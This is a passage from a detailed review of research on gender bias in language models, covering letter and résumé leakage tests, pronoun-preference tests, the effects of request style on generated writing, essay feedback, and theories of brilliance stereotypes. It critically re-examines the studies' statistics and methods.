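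Leininger and colleagues tested ethnicity separately by trying to tell résumés with German names from those with Turkish names. Accuracy was 50.0% for GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3 8B and 52.1% for Gemini, and the highest for any model was 56.6%. These results do not rule out a faint difference spread over many words, because the procedure favored classifiers that use very few words.

### Recommendation letters for medical residents

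In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (April 2026), Alexander, Pal and colleagues applied the test to 8,992 human-written letters for applicants to an American anesthesiology residency program. They replaced names with placeholders and changed every masculine word on a long list to its feminine equivalent, so that "he" became "she" and "father" became "mother". They then trained three classifiers on 80% of the letters and kept 10% for the final test.

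The best of the three, a small language model called DistilBERT, reached 63% accuracy and a macro F1 of about 57%. Alexander and colleagues then removed the ten nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives that pointed most strongly to each gender and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell to 60%. They describe both accuracies as above chance.

However, 6,205 of the letters (69%) were for men, so always answering "male" would be more accurate than DistilBERT was, both before and after the removal. The highest accuracy given in the abstract, 68%, is also below this 69% baseline. The other measures are needed to tell whether the classifier learned anything. The baseline figures in the table are calculated from the class balance.

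| Classifier and letters | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "male" | 69.0% | 50.0% | 0.41 |
| DistilBERT, names removed only | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.999 |
| DistilBERT, explicit markers neutralized | 63.3% | 57.3% | 0.577 |
| DistilBERT, predictive words also removed | 59.7% | 56.0% | 0.55 |
| Llama 2, explicit markers neutralized | 61.2% | 56.3% | 0.561 |
| Llama 2, predictive words also removed | 69.0% | 50.0% | 0.408 |

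DistilBERT found a weak gender signal in the letters. It answered "female" for 40% of the women's letters and 26% of the men's, and with about 900 test letters, that 14-point gap is unlikely to be chance. With this class balance, random guessing can't reach a macro F1 much above 0.50, however often it answers "female".

Removing the predictive words lowered DistilBERT's balanced accuracy by only 1.3 points. A drop that small could easily be chance, and it suggests that the remaining signal was spread over many other words. Llama 2's macro F1 fell by 15 points, leaving its scores identical to those of a program that always answers "male". The retrained classifier had stopped telling the letters apart, which may be a failure of training and doesn't prove that the cues were gone.

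Even the weak leakage has more than one possible source. "Military" and "combat" predicted that an applicant was a man, and these words probably describe what some applicants had done. "Delightful" and "wonderful" predicted that an applicant was a woman, and are more likely to reflect the letter writer's choice of words. Residency applicants usually submit several letters each, and the paper says the letters were split randomly but not whether each applicant's letters were kept together. If one letter about an army medic was in the training set and another was in the test set, the classifier could have recognized the applicant.

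The words that influence a classifier's guess can also be hard to interpret. Deleting "leadership" changed DistilBERT's guess from male to female nine times and from female to male three times, and Alexander and colleagues infer that the word is associated with men. But in their word frequencies, "leadership" is among the nouns more typical of women's letters. A classifier weighs each word together with all the others, so a word may push its guess toward one gender even if writers use that word more often for the other.

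### Hiding gender while keeping the job-relevant content

Before chatbots were in common use, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) examined how much an employer would have to delete from job applications for them to reveal nothing about gender. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* used 709,000 résumés submitted to eight American IT firms. To reduce career differences, the researchers paired 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar experience, degrees and skills. They then removed progressively more of the text.

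| Removed from the résumés | Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word-based | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word-based | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word-based | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word-based | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.78 |
| Also the 10,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 20,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.64 |
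| Also the 40,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.54 |

BigBird, a language model for long documents, predicted gender from the same résumés more accurately than the word-based classifier did. A leakage score is therefore a lower limit on how much gender information a text contains, since a better classifier may detect cues that a simpler one missed. This applies to the German study too, because its classifier used only single words.

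Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a program to predict which applicants the firms had called back. They could lower the AUC for predicting gender to about 0.7 without harming the callback predictions. Hiding gender further made those predictions worse, and the program was useless once gender was almost hidden. Some words carry information about both gender and callbacks. Among the most predictive words were "grace" and "hopper", presumably from the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing. Deleting them removes evidence of both an applicant's gender and a professional activity.

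The trade-off may be different in practice, because the researchers did not retrain BigBird or the screening program after removing words. The AUC of 0.54 shows that the old classifier no longer worked, but a new one might have found cues in the remaining words. A retrained screening program might also have been more accurate on the shorter résumés. The original program learned from the firms' past decisions, so if those decisions favored men, some of the lost accuracy came from reproducing the firms' bias less closely.

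### What leakage does not prove

A classifier can predict gender with high accuracy from texts that put no one at a disadvantage. It uses any difference that separates the groups, so a harmless choice between two nouns counts as much as a slight on someone's ability if both predict gender equally well. Leininger and colleagues call leakage a prerequisite for bias at a later stage. A program that sees only neutralized text cannot favor one gender on average if the texts for both are alike. If the texts differ, whether one gender is favored depends on how the program or person reading them responds to the difference.

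A harmful difference can also be too rare to predict from. Suppose a model writes 5,000 letters for each gender and adds a remark such as "may struggle under pressure" to 3% of the women's and 1% of the men's. The best a classifier can do with this remark is to answer "woman" when it appears and guess otherwise, which gives an accuracy of

50% + (3% − 1%) ÷ 2 = 51%

The remark appears in 150 women's letters and 50 men's, far too big a gap to be luck. Yet the classifier's 51% accuracy looks like chance, because with 2,000 letters in the test set, the standard deviation is 1.1 points.

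*Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron, 2016) found the same weakness more generally. In its simulations, tests based on accuracy detected differences between groups less often than tests that compared the groups directly, partly because accuracy records only whether each guess is right or wrong. An auditor concerned with a particular harm should therefore measure it directly, and use the leakage test to look for differences that nobody thought to measure.

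### Common faults in leakage tests

Lists of gendered words are rarely complete. Parasurama and Sedoc's list included "he", "her" and "mother" but not "his", "mom", "brother" or "actress", and all four of these missing words were among BigBird's most predictive. So some of the leakage they measured came from explicitly gendered words.

Removing names and pronouns can leave traces that reveal gender. In the residency letters, a placeholder for identifying details was one of the nouns most typical of letters about women. Perhaps writers used women's names more often, or the software replaced them more reliably. Deleting placeholders before training avoids the problem.

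Letters about the same applicant or from the same biography should stay in the same set, as the profiles did in the German study, so that near-duplicates don't appear in both the training and test sets. Repeated names can cause a similar problem. That study used the same 40 names for training and testing, so patterns in how a model wrote about a particular name could have helped the classifier. This probably mattered little, because such patterns should also have helped it predict ethnicity.

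An auditor who tries 20 classifiers on the test set and reports the best score will often beat chance by luck. The auditor should choose the classifier using only the training data.

A control run can expose several of these faults. The auditor divides the women's names at random into two groups and trains the classifier to tell the groups apart, with different names in the training and test sets. Both groups contain only women's names, so accuracy should be close to 50%. If it is clearly higher, the procedure is picking up something other than gender.

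## Testing prompts and sentences that do not state a gender

Researchers test models in two ways when the text doesn't state anyone's gender. In one, they take a sentence that suits a man and a woman equally well and check which pronoun the model considers more probable. In the other, they rewrite the user's request in language more common among women or among men, while keeping the task the same.

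### Choosing sentences by their words

The test of 28 models in Belém's AIhub article is of the first kind. Belém and colleagues looked for sentences whose words lean towards neither "he" nor "she". To find them, they measured how closely each word is associated with each pronoun in the Pile, a large public collection of text used to train several of the models.

Their measure is built on pointwise mutual information (PMI):

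PMI(*w*, "she") = ln[P(*w* and "she" together) ÷ (P(*w*) × P("she"))]

"Together" means within the same stretch of ten words, and PMI is 0 when the two occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. As with the German texts, a word's gender score is the difference between its two PMIs:

δ(*w*) = PMI(*w*, "she") − PMI(*w*, "he")

In an invented example, a million stretches of text include 60,000 with "he" and 20,000 with "she". The word "vacations" appears in 500 stretches. By chance, 30 of those would also contain "he" and 10 would contain "she". If the actual counts are 36 and 12, both PMIs are ln(1.2) = 0.18, and the score is 0. If "dress" also appears in 500 stretches, 30 with "he" and 20 with "she", its PMI is 0 with "he" and ln(2) = 0.69 with "she", so its score is 0.69. The score for "dress" leans female even though the word occurs more often with "he", because the score corrects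 for "he" being three times as common as "she".

A sentence passes if its most gendered word stays within a limit, usually 0.65 in either direction. With natural logarithms, a word can be up to 1.9 times as common around one pronoun as around the other. An average would be more lenient, since a male-leaning word and a female-leaning one could cancel out.

Belém and colleagues applied the limit to Winobias and Winogender, two older sets of sentences about people in various occupations, and kept only 409 of 1,586 sentences from the first and 107 of 240 from the second. They therefore had ChatGPT write new sentences, each built around one of 500 words with scores close to zero. For each word, ChatGPT wrote some sentences with "he" and some with "she", in three sets with maximum sentence lengths of 5, 10 and 20 words. The team swapped the pronouns to make pairs, had ChatGPT reject any pair in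 which either sentence sounded unlikely, and then applied the same limit.

### Comparing the two versions

Both versions are identical up to the pronoun, so the probabilities of the earlier words cancel out, which leaves

P(he version) ÷ P(she version) = [P("he" | words before) ÷ P("she" | words before)] × [P(words after | "he") ÷ P(words after | "she")]

Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 3% and "she" 2% after "We appreciate that", and gives the rest of the sentence 10% after "he" and 9% after "she". The "he" version is then 1.5 × 1.11 = 1.67 times as probable as the "she" version. Belém and colleagues count a pair as even-handed if neither version is more than 1.65 times as probable as the other, so this pair narrowly counts as male-leaning. In their actual test, 22 of the 28 models favored "he" in this sentence.

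The limit is fairly strict. A model exceeds it if it assigns 63% of the probability to one version and 37% to the other. Small differences can also exceed it because they multiply across words. If each of ten words after the pronoun is 6% more probable in one version, the ratio reaches about 1.8.

The models included Llama 2, Mistral 7B, OLMo and the Pythia family, all from early 2024 or before. Most were base models, which have had no post-training. The table gives results for the sentences that passed the 0.65 limit. A model leans male on a dataset if more pairs lean male than female.

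| Dataset | Sentence pairs | Even-handed pairs, lowest to highest model | Models leaning male |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, up to 5 words | 3,698 | 9% to 41% | 17 of 28 |
| New, up to 10 words | 3,401 | 14% to 36% | 16 of 28 |
| New, up to 20 words | 2,828 | 15% to 34% | 13 of 28 |
| Winobias | 409 | 5% to 31% | 28 of 28 |
| Winogender | 107 | 3% to 44% | 28 of 28 |

The 9% to 41% range in the paper's abstract matches only the results for the shortest sentences. On every dataset, every model favored one version in more than half of the pairs. Removing the gendered words made little difference, changing the share of even-handed pairs by at most 1.3 percentage points on the shortest sentences.

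The direction of the bias is much less consistent. On Winobias, the share of male-leaning pairs was 48 to 94 percentage points higher than the share of female-leaning pairs, depending on the model. On Winogender, the gap was 30 to 92 points. On the new sentences, roughly half the models leaned male and half leaned female.

### Whether neutral words make a neutral sentence

A sentence can imply a gender even if each of its words passes the filter. "Water" and "broke" are common near either pronoun, but "her water broke" describes a woman in labor. PMI for single words can't detect such combinations.

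The filter also misses some single words. Belém and colleagues give the example "Brad is known for [his/her] creativity". It passed even a stricter limit of 0.5, and only ChatGPT's plausibility check removed it. One reason may be that some words have no score. A word has a score only if it occurs at least once near each pronoun, and only 46% of the English vocabulary the researchers extracted from the Pile does. A word that never occurs near "she" may be strongly male, but it has no score that could exceed the limit.

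The scores also depend on the choice of reference words. The team recalculated them with other pairs in place of "she" and "he". "Her" and "his" produced a similar ranking of words, but "aunt" and "uncle" tended to reverse it. A word that is neutral between "he" and "she" may therefore not be neutral between other male and female words.

These gaps probably explain the results for individual pairs more than the overall result. Six computer scientists checked 100 sentences from each new dataset and on average judged 97% of them neutral. If the remaining sentences are similar, leftover gendered content can't explain why models favored one version in at least 59% of the pairs. But they checked only the new sentences. The Winobias and Winogender sentences still name an occupation, and the team did not apply the plausibility check to them.

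### How far the frequency of "he" explains the result

English text contains more "he" than "she", and the gender score removes exactly this difference. A model trained on the text learns it anyway. For a single word *w*, the Pile implies

P("he" | *w*) ÷ P("she" | *w*) = [P("he") ÷ P("she")] × e^(−δ(*w*))

For a neutral word, δ is 0 and the ratio equals the overall ratio of "he" to "she". In the invented example, "vacations" has a score of 0 but still occurs with "he" three times as often as with "she". A model that had learned the text perfectly would favor "he" by three to one in a sentence of such words, far beyond the 1.65 limit. Belém and colleagues argue that a model should favor neither gender when sentences contain minimal gender correlations, but their filter doesn't account for how much more often "he" occurs than "she" overall.

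The Winobias results fit this explanation well. All 28 models leaned further towards "he" after the filter. The full dataset includes occupations with strong female associations, which pull some sentences towards "she". Once words strongly associated with either gender are gone, there is less to offset the general preference for "he".

The overall frequency of "he" can't explain the results on the new sentences. It predicts a male lean, but the direction of the lean varies between models trained on nearly the same text. On the shortest sentences, the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters had 61 points more male-leaning than female-leaning pairs, while the 2.8-billion version had 52 points more female-leaning ones. Both were trained on the Pile. A second 1.4-billion model, trained on the Pile with duplicate documents removed, leaned female by 56 points.

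The position of the pronoun may be part of the explanation. At least half of the shortest sentences begin with it, so the comparison includes the probability the model gives to "He" or "She" as the first word of a text. This affects thousands of pairs at once, and a quirk of training could favor either pronoun. In Winobias and Winogender, the pronoun usually comes eight or nine words into the sentence, after an occupation.

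An auditor could test both explanations by reporting the two factors of the probability ratio separately. The first shows which pronoun the model assigns a higher probability. The second shows whether the rest of the sentence is more probable after "he" or "she", and it does not depend directly on how common each pronoun is. A model could strongly favor "he" in the first factor and show no preference in the second, in which case it would write about too many men but write the same things about men and women.

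*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) reports a similar result in speech translation. The training data contained more masculine than feminine forms, but the models did not reproduce the gender pattern of each term. They seem to have learned a general preference for masculine forms and applied it even to terms that were more often feminine in the training data.

Even when the frequency of "he" explains a model's preference for the word, it doesn't justify that preference. If a user asks for a welcome note to a new colleague without stating the colleague's gender, nothing in the request makes "he" correct.

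### What later tests of pronoun choice add

Older tests mostly use occupations, so *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (Sabir and Sharma, 2025) examines the other words in a sentence. Its 837 distinct sentences follow a pattern such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by [him/her]". Replacing the occupation with "someone" lowered the male share of the score from 0.51 to 0.40 for GPT-2 XL, an early model.

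The choice of neutral word mattered as much as the occupation. Replacing the occupation with "someone" lowered GPT-J's male share from 0.53 to 0.41, while replacing it with "person" raised it to 0.65. An auditor who uses either word as a neutral baseline would therefore compare the occupations with a word that already favours one gender. Another weakness of the sentences is that the pronoun need not refer to the subject. In "Someone mentioned that the recipe was crafted by her", "her" most naturally refers to a different person.

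Sabir and Sharma also conclude that action verbs lean male and object nouns lean female. They combined the model's probability for a pronoun with the similarity between the pronoun and the verb or noun in a separate set of word embeddings. When they tested GPT-2 XL on their own sentences, nouns leaned female with all five sets of embeddings they tried, but verbs leaned male with only three. Some of the measured bias must therefore come from the embeddings. On Winobias and Winogender, verbs leaned strongly male with every set, although GPT-2 XL already favored male pronouns there before they factored in the similarity.

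A model's gender preference can shift easily. *Guilt by Association* (2026) reports that the mere presence of a gendered concept in a scene changes the gender a model assumes. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used "they" more and "he" less when prompts contained instructions and a reference to gender, as prompts in many bias tests do. Such tests may therefore make a model seem more neutral than it is in ordinary use.

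The evidence on model size is mixed. Belém and colleagues found no consistent trend. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared models of different sizes trained on the same public data and found that larger text generators chose male pronouns less often on Winogender sentences, though a strong male preference remained.

### Rewriting the user's request

Other tests vary the user's writing style. In the Johns Hopkins University study *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) examined whether style changes the help users get with workplace writing.

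They took 427 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. They had GPT-4 write two versions of each request. One used features that linguists have found more often in women's language, including hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), collective words ("our team") and expressive adjectives ("lovely"). The other was more direct and used "I" rather than "we". They then gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model, all released in 2023 or 2024.

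The models generally responded to the hedged requests with simpler and less formal writing. The pattern was clearest for emails and weakest for resignation letters, and Mistral's job applications did not follow it. Van Koevering and Field did not report standardized effect sizes, but their averages for GPT-4 show how large the differences were. The formality figures come from the main experiment, and the other figures come from a repeat of it.

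| GPT-4's responses | After a hedged request | After a direct request |
|---|---|---|
| Emails: formality score | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Emails: school grade level | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Job applications: formality score | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Job applications: school grade level | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| Job applications: average word length | 5.27 letters | 5.41 letters |

The abstract describes these effects as large, but a gap of less than half a school grade would be hard to notice in a single letter. The abstract also describes responses to hedged requests as shorter, and Dobson (2026) repeated this in a news report, *When 'I think' costs you*. But word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails in the main experiment, and it did not differ for any document type in the repeat. The paper contradicts itself on the formality of resignation letters, reporting a significant difference in the text (p = 0.033)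 but not in the table (p = 0.24).

The rewriting may have changed more than style. Three people rated how realistic the requests seemed on a scale of 1 to 5. The hedged versions averaged 3.35, the direct versions 4.33, and real requests 4.37. One student's request for help with an email to a professor became a question about whether the chatbot could "perhaps guide me on how to write" it. A chatbot could reasonably answer that question with advice, which would naturally be less formal than an email. Raters judged that 57 of 60 rewritten requests kept the original task, but such small shifts could still produce small differences in the responses.

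The measurements also seem to cover everything the chatbot wrote. In the paper's example, the model responds to "Let's compose an email together" with a friendly introduction and then a draft. The introduction lowers the formality score, although the user would delete it before sending the email. Scoring only the finished document would avoid this problem.

### Whether the models respond to gender or to style

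Van Koevering and Field repeated the experiment with an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name. The names had no significant effect on complexity in any type of document, but the effect of the language remained. They suggest that models may use style as a stand-in for gender and so produce stereotyped writing.

The result for names is evidence against that explanation. If GPT-4 wrote more simply because it inferred that the user was a woman, a woman's name should have had some effect too. The test isn't decisive, since a name at the end of a request is a weak cue and may not be the user's. The result doesn't contradict the letter studies, which measured agentic and communal language rather than complexity.

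The team also used a simple classifier on the Llama model's internal activity. It could tell hedged from direct requests with 98.8% accuracy, and male from female names with 71.7%. The high accuracy for style is unsurprising, because the hedged requests use "maybe" often and the direct ones don't. Both accuracies peaked at the same layer, but this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since a layer can hold many kinds of information. The researchers describe the style and gender signals as largely independent.

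The effect on women as a group depends on how often women and men write this way. Of real WildChat requests, 5.1% contained a hedge and 0.66% contained a tag question, while the rewritten email requests averaged nine hedges each. As an invented example, suppose 7% of women's requests and 4% of men's contain enough of this language to lower a job application by 0.45 of a school grade. The average gap between women's and men's applications would be 0.03 × 0.45 ≈ 0.01 of a grade, but anyone who wrote this way, woman or man, would get an application 0.45 of a grade lower.

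### Feedback on student essays

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, compared how "implicit" and "explicit" gender cues affected LLM feedback on 600 student essays. The implicit cue was the gendered words in an essay, not its writing style. The researchers swapped these words without stating the author's gender, so that a passage about a boy who dreams of being a cowboy became one about a girl who dreams of being a cowgirl. For the explicit cue, they left the essay unchanged and described its author as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school.

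They converted each piece of feedback into an embedding, measured the distances between the groups, and compared these with the distances they got after randomly shuffling the group labels. The table shows the effect sizes, where 0 means no shift.

| Model | Male words changed to female | Female words changed to male | Author John or Emily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
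| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 0.02 | 1.19 |

All six models changed their feedback when male words became female, but none clearly did when female words became male. Du and colleagues interpret this as an asymmetric gender bias. As a check, they ran 300 unchanged essays a second time. Three of the models, including GPT-5 mini, still showed a shift with a p-value below 0.05, so the p-values alone are unreliable. The shifts from the swapped words were at least 25 times as large as those in the check, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

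A distance between embeddings doesn't show whether the feedback was better or worse. Feedback on the cowgirl essay has to mention cowgirls, and feedback to Emily may begin with her name. Shuffling the labels doesn't control for these differences, because they vary with the labels. The published methods don't describe removing names or gendered words from the feedback before comparing it, as a leakage test would. Llama's effect size of 1.19 could reflect very different advice or just a habit of greeting the student by name. Repeating these words can't be the whole explanation, though, because it should cause a shift in both directions.

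The team also read examples and counted certain phrases in samples of 50. In the examples, GPT-4o mini gave John more optional suggestions, such as advice on what to do "if you're interested", and gave Emily more instructions, such as "Avoid overly complex sentences". But the team chose these examples from groups of feedback that already differed clearly. The counts are much closer. The score for phrases that support the student's autonomy was 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. If a lower score is a disadvantage, Alex, the student with no stated gender, was the most disadvantaged.

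### When matching the user's register is a service

One could argue that the models are giving users the register, or level of formality, that they want. Someone who writes casually may want a casual email, since a stiff one would sound unlike them. Easier text is also often better, and a cover letter at grade level 13.3 has no obvious disadvantage compared with one at 13.7.

A model that ignored users' styles and gave everyone the same formal letter would treat men and women equally, but it would also erase much of what makes their writing their own. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found that models asked to polish people's writing reduced the variation in its complexity by 21% to 50%.

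The reply is strongest when the user wants the text to sound like them, as in a message to a friend. It is weaker for a job application, which an employer will read. "Maybe we could write this together?" is a polite way to address a chatbot and is little evidence of how the letter should sound. In the Johns Hopkins study, the hedged requests contained at least seven times as many politeness markers as the direct ones, but the models' responses to both were equally polite. Van Koevering and Field suggest that developers train models to write for the document's audience, which would keep the phrasing of the request from affecting the formality of the response as well.

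They also tried to rule out simple copying of the request's style. The complexity of the request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of GPT-4's responses. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) reported this as mirroring accounting for "a third or less" of the effect. But the 34% is a share of the total variation, most of which comes from the subject of the email or letter, and not a share of the gap between the two styles. For two equal groups whose averages are *d* standard deviations apart, the group difference explains only about *d*²/4 of the variation, or 2% when *d* is 0.3. The formality of the request explained 8.1% of the variation in the formality of emails. In principle, that is enough to account for a gap of up to 0.57 standard deviations, so copying could explain all of a modest gap.

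A better design would vary style and gender independently. An auditor could write each request in a hedged and a direct style, state that the user is a man or a woman, and fit

formality = *a* + *b* × (hedged) + *c* × (woman) + *e* × (hedged and woman)

where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. Pure register matching would make *b* negative and leave *c* and *e* at zero. If *c* is negative, the model writes less formally for women whatever their style. If *e* is negative, hedging costs a woman more than a man. The experiment with sign-off names was close to this design and found no sign of *c* or *e*, but a direct statement such as "I'm a woman applying for this job" would be a stronger cue.

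This would still leave open whether *b* itself is a service to the user. To find out, the auditor could add the audience to the request, for example "for a hiring committee, in formal English". If the model was only inferring the user's wishes from the style of the request, it should then write equally formal letters for both styles, because the request now states those wishes. If the gap remained, the model would be following the style of the request against the user's instructions.

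A third comparison would use requests that are just as informal but lack the features associated with women, such as requests with slang or abbreviations. If these lowered the formality as much as hedges and expressive adjectives do, the effect would come from informality in general. If hedges and expressive adjectives lowered it more, the model would be treating the style associated with women differently from other informal styles. The requests would have to match in length, clarity and what they ask for, and the rewritten requests in the Johns Hopkins study did not fully match.

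Finally, the auditor could recruit women and men to write their own requests for the same task. Each person would then choose between a letter based on their own wording and one based on a standard version of the request, without knowing which was which. If most people preferred the letter that followed their own style, matching would help them, at least in their own judgement, though an employer might prefer the other letter.

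## Explaining why models associate ability with men

The usual explanation for gender bias in model-written praise starts with people and ends with the prompt:

1. People credit men with talent more often than women.
2. Their writing carries this stereotype into the text that models learn from.
3. Models learn to associate words for talent with men.
4. A man's name in a prompt therefore makes ability words more probable.
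5. A prompt with few facts leaves more for the model to invent, so the association has more influence.

Each step is plausible, but researchers have mostly tested the steps separately, and correlations between neighbouring steps don't establish that the first is linked to the last. If A and B have a correlation of 0.5, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

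The size of the effect that the chain has to explain is also unclear. The odds ratio of 1.08 for ability words in ChatGPT's letters could easily be due to chance. The 13% difference in bedtime stories is clearer, but it hardly matched what readers noticed. The evidence for a gap in agentic language is stronger, but whatever causes that gap may not affect ability words.

### Stereotypes about brilliance

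Women earn about as many doctorates as men in some sciences but far fewer in others, and they are a minority in some humanities, such as philosophy. In 2015 Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues proposed that women are scarce in fields whose members believe that success takes raw talent, because women are commonly stereotyped as having less of it. To test this, Leslie's team asked 1,820 academics in 30 disciplines how far they agreed with statements such as that a top scholar needs "a special aptitude that just can't be taught", as Storage, Horne and colleagues describe in *The Frequency of “Brilliant” and “Genius” in Teaching Evaluations* (2016). The more a field's members agreed, the fewer of its doctorates went to women. Across the 18 fields that Storage's team used, the correlation was −0.72.

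*Women are underrepresented in fields where success is believed to require brilliance* (Meyer, Cimpian and Leslie, 2015) reports two further studies that found a similar pattern in the public's beliefs about each field. The results are what one would expect if people doubted women's brilliance, but they don't measure that doubt, because both surveys asked about fields, not about men and women.

*Changing perspectives*, an article about trainee teachers, cites a study by Bian and colleagues in which girls as young as six were less likely than boys to associate high intellectual ability with their own gender. Forbes' *We Still Think Brilliance Is A Male Trait And It’s Hurting Women* reports on five experiments from 2020 in which adults associated brilliance with women when asked outright, but with men in tests of automatic associations.

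This disagreement matters for the explanation because models learn from what people write, not from their reaction times. An automatic association can reach a model only if it affects the words people choose, and people writing about a colleague may choose their words as carefully as people answering a survey.

### Brilliance in teaching reviews

Students' anonymous reviews of their teachers provide the clearest evidence that the stereotype appears in text. Storage and colleagues used a tool that counts words in over 14 million reviews on RateMyProfessors.com, separately for male and female teachers. The table gives each word's frequency in reviews of men divided by its frequency in reviews of women.

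| Word | Men's frequency ÷ women's |
|---|---|
| Genius | 3.10 |
| Brilliant | 1.81 |
| Excellent | 1.08 |
| Amazing | 0.91 |

The tool reports how often a word appears per million words for each gender, so the ratios don't simply reflect a larger number of male teachers. The near-equal figures for "excellent" and "amazing" suggest that students were not just more enthusiastic about men. A later analysis of reviews from the same site, *Contextualizing gender disparities in online teaching evaluations for professors*, found that students described men in terms of intelligence and women in terms of supportiveness and organization.

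These differences are large, but some of the gap could reflect the individuals described, as with letters written by people. The pattern also doesn't hold in all writing about academics. In the letters described earlier, particle physicists used "brilliant" more often about women, and the gap in ability words among economists was too small to distinguish from chance. Most recommendation letters are confidential, so training text probably contains many more public reviews than letters. A model asked for a letter might therefore reproduce patterns of praise from other kinds of writing.

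The training text matters too. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared Wikipedia with CC-100, a collection of ordinary web pages, and found a stronger association between "professor" and masculine pronouns in Wikipedia. None of these studies counted ability words in the full training text of a chatbot. The PMI score that Belém and colleagues calculated for words in the Pile would be a direct way to do so.

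### Changing the training text

The best evidence that associations in text cause associations in a model comes from an experiment on pronouns. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested two sizes of OLMo 2, a model whose developers published its training text and copies saved during training. They gave it sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which person the pronoun referred to. They then selected the occupations for which the model answered correctly only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype.

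Next they took a batch of training text and swapped the pronouns in every document that mentioned one of these occupations, such as changing "he" to "she" for a stereotypically male job. They went back to the copy of the model saved just before that batch and repeated the training, once with the altered text and once with the original. They ran each version three times because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

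The altered text reduced the accuracy gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences in both model sizes, and for both stereotypically male and stereotypically female occupations. Only the pronouns had changed, so the original text must have caused at least part of the bias.

The experiment involved an early stage of training and a task about who a pronoun refers to, so it can't show that the same process affects praise. The speech translation results in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* also showed that models don't always copy associations word by word. A general preference for masculine forms could make a model write "he" too often without making it call men more talented.

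### Masculine words and abstract words

In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (November 2026), Guilbeault and Desikan make the much broader claim that abstract concepts in general have masculine associations, and that this may underlie narrower stereotypes, such as the belief that men are more rational or better at mathematics.

They took 39,953 English words and 62,889 phrases that people had rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). A concrete word, such as "rock", names something people can easily perceive, unlike an abstract word such as "justice". They measured gender associations using embeddings from 12 language models. In each model they subtracted the embedding of "woman" from that of "man", did the same for four similar pairs, and averaged the results to get a direction from feminine to masculine. A word's score is the cosine of the angle between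 its embedding and that direction.

More masculine terms were more abstract, with an average correlation between masculinity and concreteness of −0.085 for single words and −0.252 for phrases. One of the 12 models showed a small reversal for single words. These correlations are small. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in concreteness that gender association accounts for, which is 0.7% for words and 6.4% for phrases. Another way to read a correlation is to draw two terms at random and ask how often the more masculine one is also the more abstract. If both measures follow bell curves, the probability is

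½ + arcsin(|*r*|) ÷ π

which gives 53% for words and 58% for phrases, compared with 50% by chance. About half of the association for phrases disappeared when Guilbeault and Desikan accounted for the frequency, length and part of speech of the words within them.

Abstraction is also different from ability. "Talent" is abstract, but so are "diligence", "kindness" and "incompetence". An association between men and abstract words of every kind would not explain why a model called a man gifted and a woman hardworking. The results by part of speech weaken the connection further. Verbs and adverbs leaned masculine, which Guilbeault and Desikan relate to stereotypes about men and action. Adjectives were also abstract but did not lean masculine on average, and most of the words that auditors count as ability words are adjectives.

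A further limitation is that none of the 12 models is a chatbot. They include older systems such as word2vec, BERT and GPT-2, and newer ones built to produce embeddings. Guilbeault and Desikan therefore also examined word associations from Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral, which had each listed the first words that came up in response to thousands of cue words. More abstract cues tended to get more masculine responses, with average correlations of −0.22, −0.18 and −0.14 between the cue's concreteness and the responses' masculinity. The figure for people was −0.18.

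This support isn't fully independent, because the same 12 models scored the gender of the responses. An abstract cue such as "justice" is likely to prompt other abstract words, which those models already score as more masculine. Guilbeault and Desikan describe their evidence as correlational.

### From a man's name to praise for ability

Shihadeh, Ackerman and colleagues (2022) ran the earliest test with matched prompts to focus on brilliance, in *Brilliance Bias in GPT-3*. They generated 3,200 stories with the original GPT-3 and another 3,200 with InstructGPT, a post-trained version. Both models are now long out of date. They gave GPT-3 openings to continue, such as "Chloe is super smart", and instructed InstructGPT to write a story about a woman or a man who is a genius.

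In InstructGPT's stories, the words most typical of men included "invented", "created" and "tinkering", and those most typical of women included "learning" and "striving". One male genius was an inventor who could solve any problem, while a female genius was very beautiful and had many suitors. With both models, men scored higher for power and agency, and women scored higher for positive sentiment.

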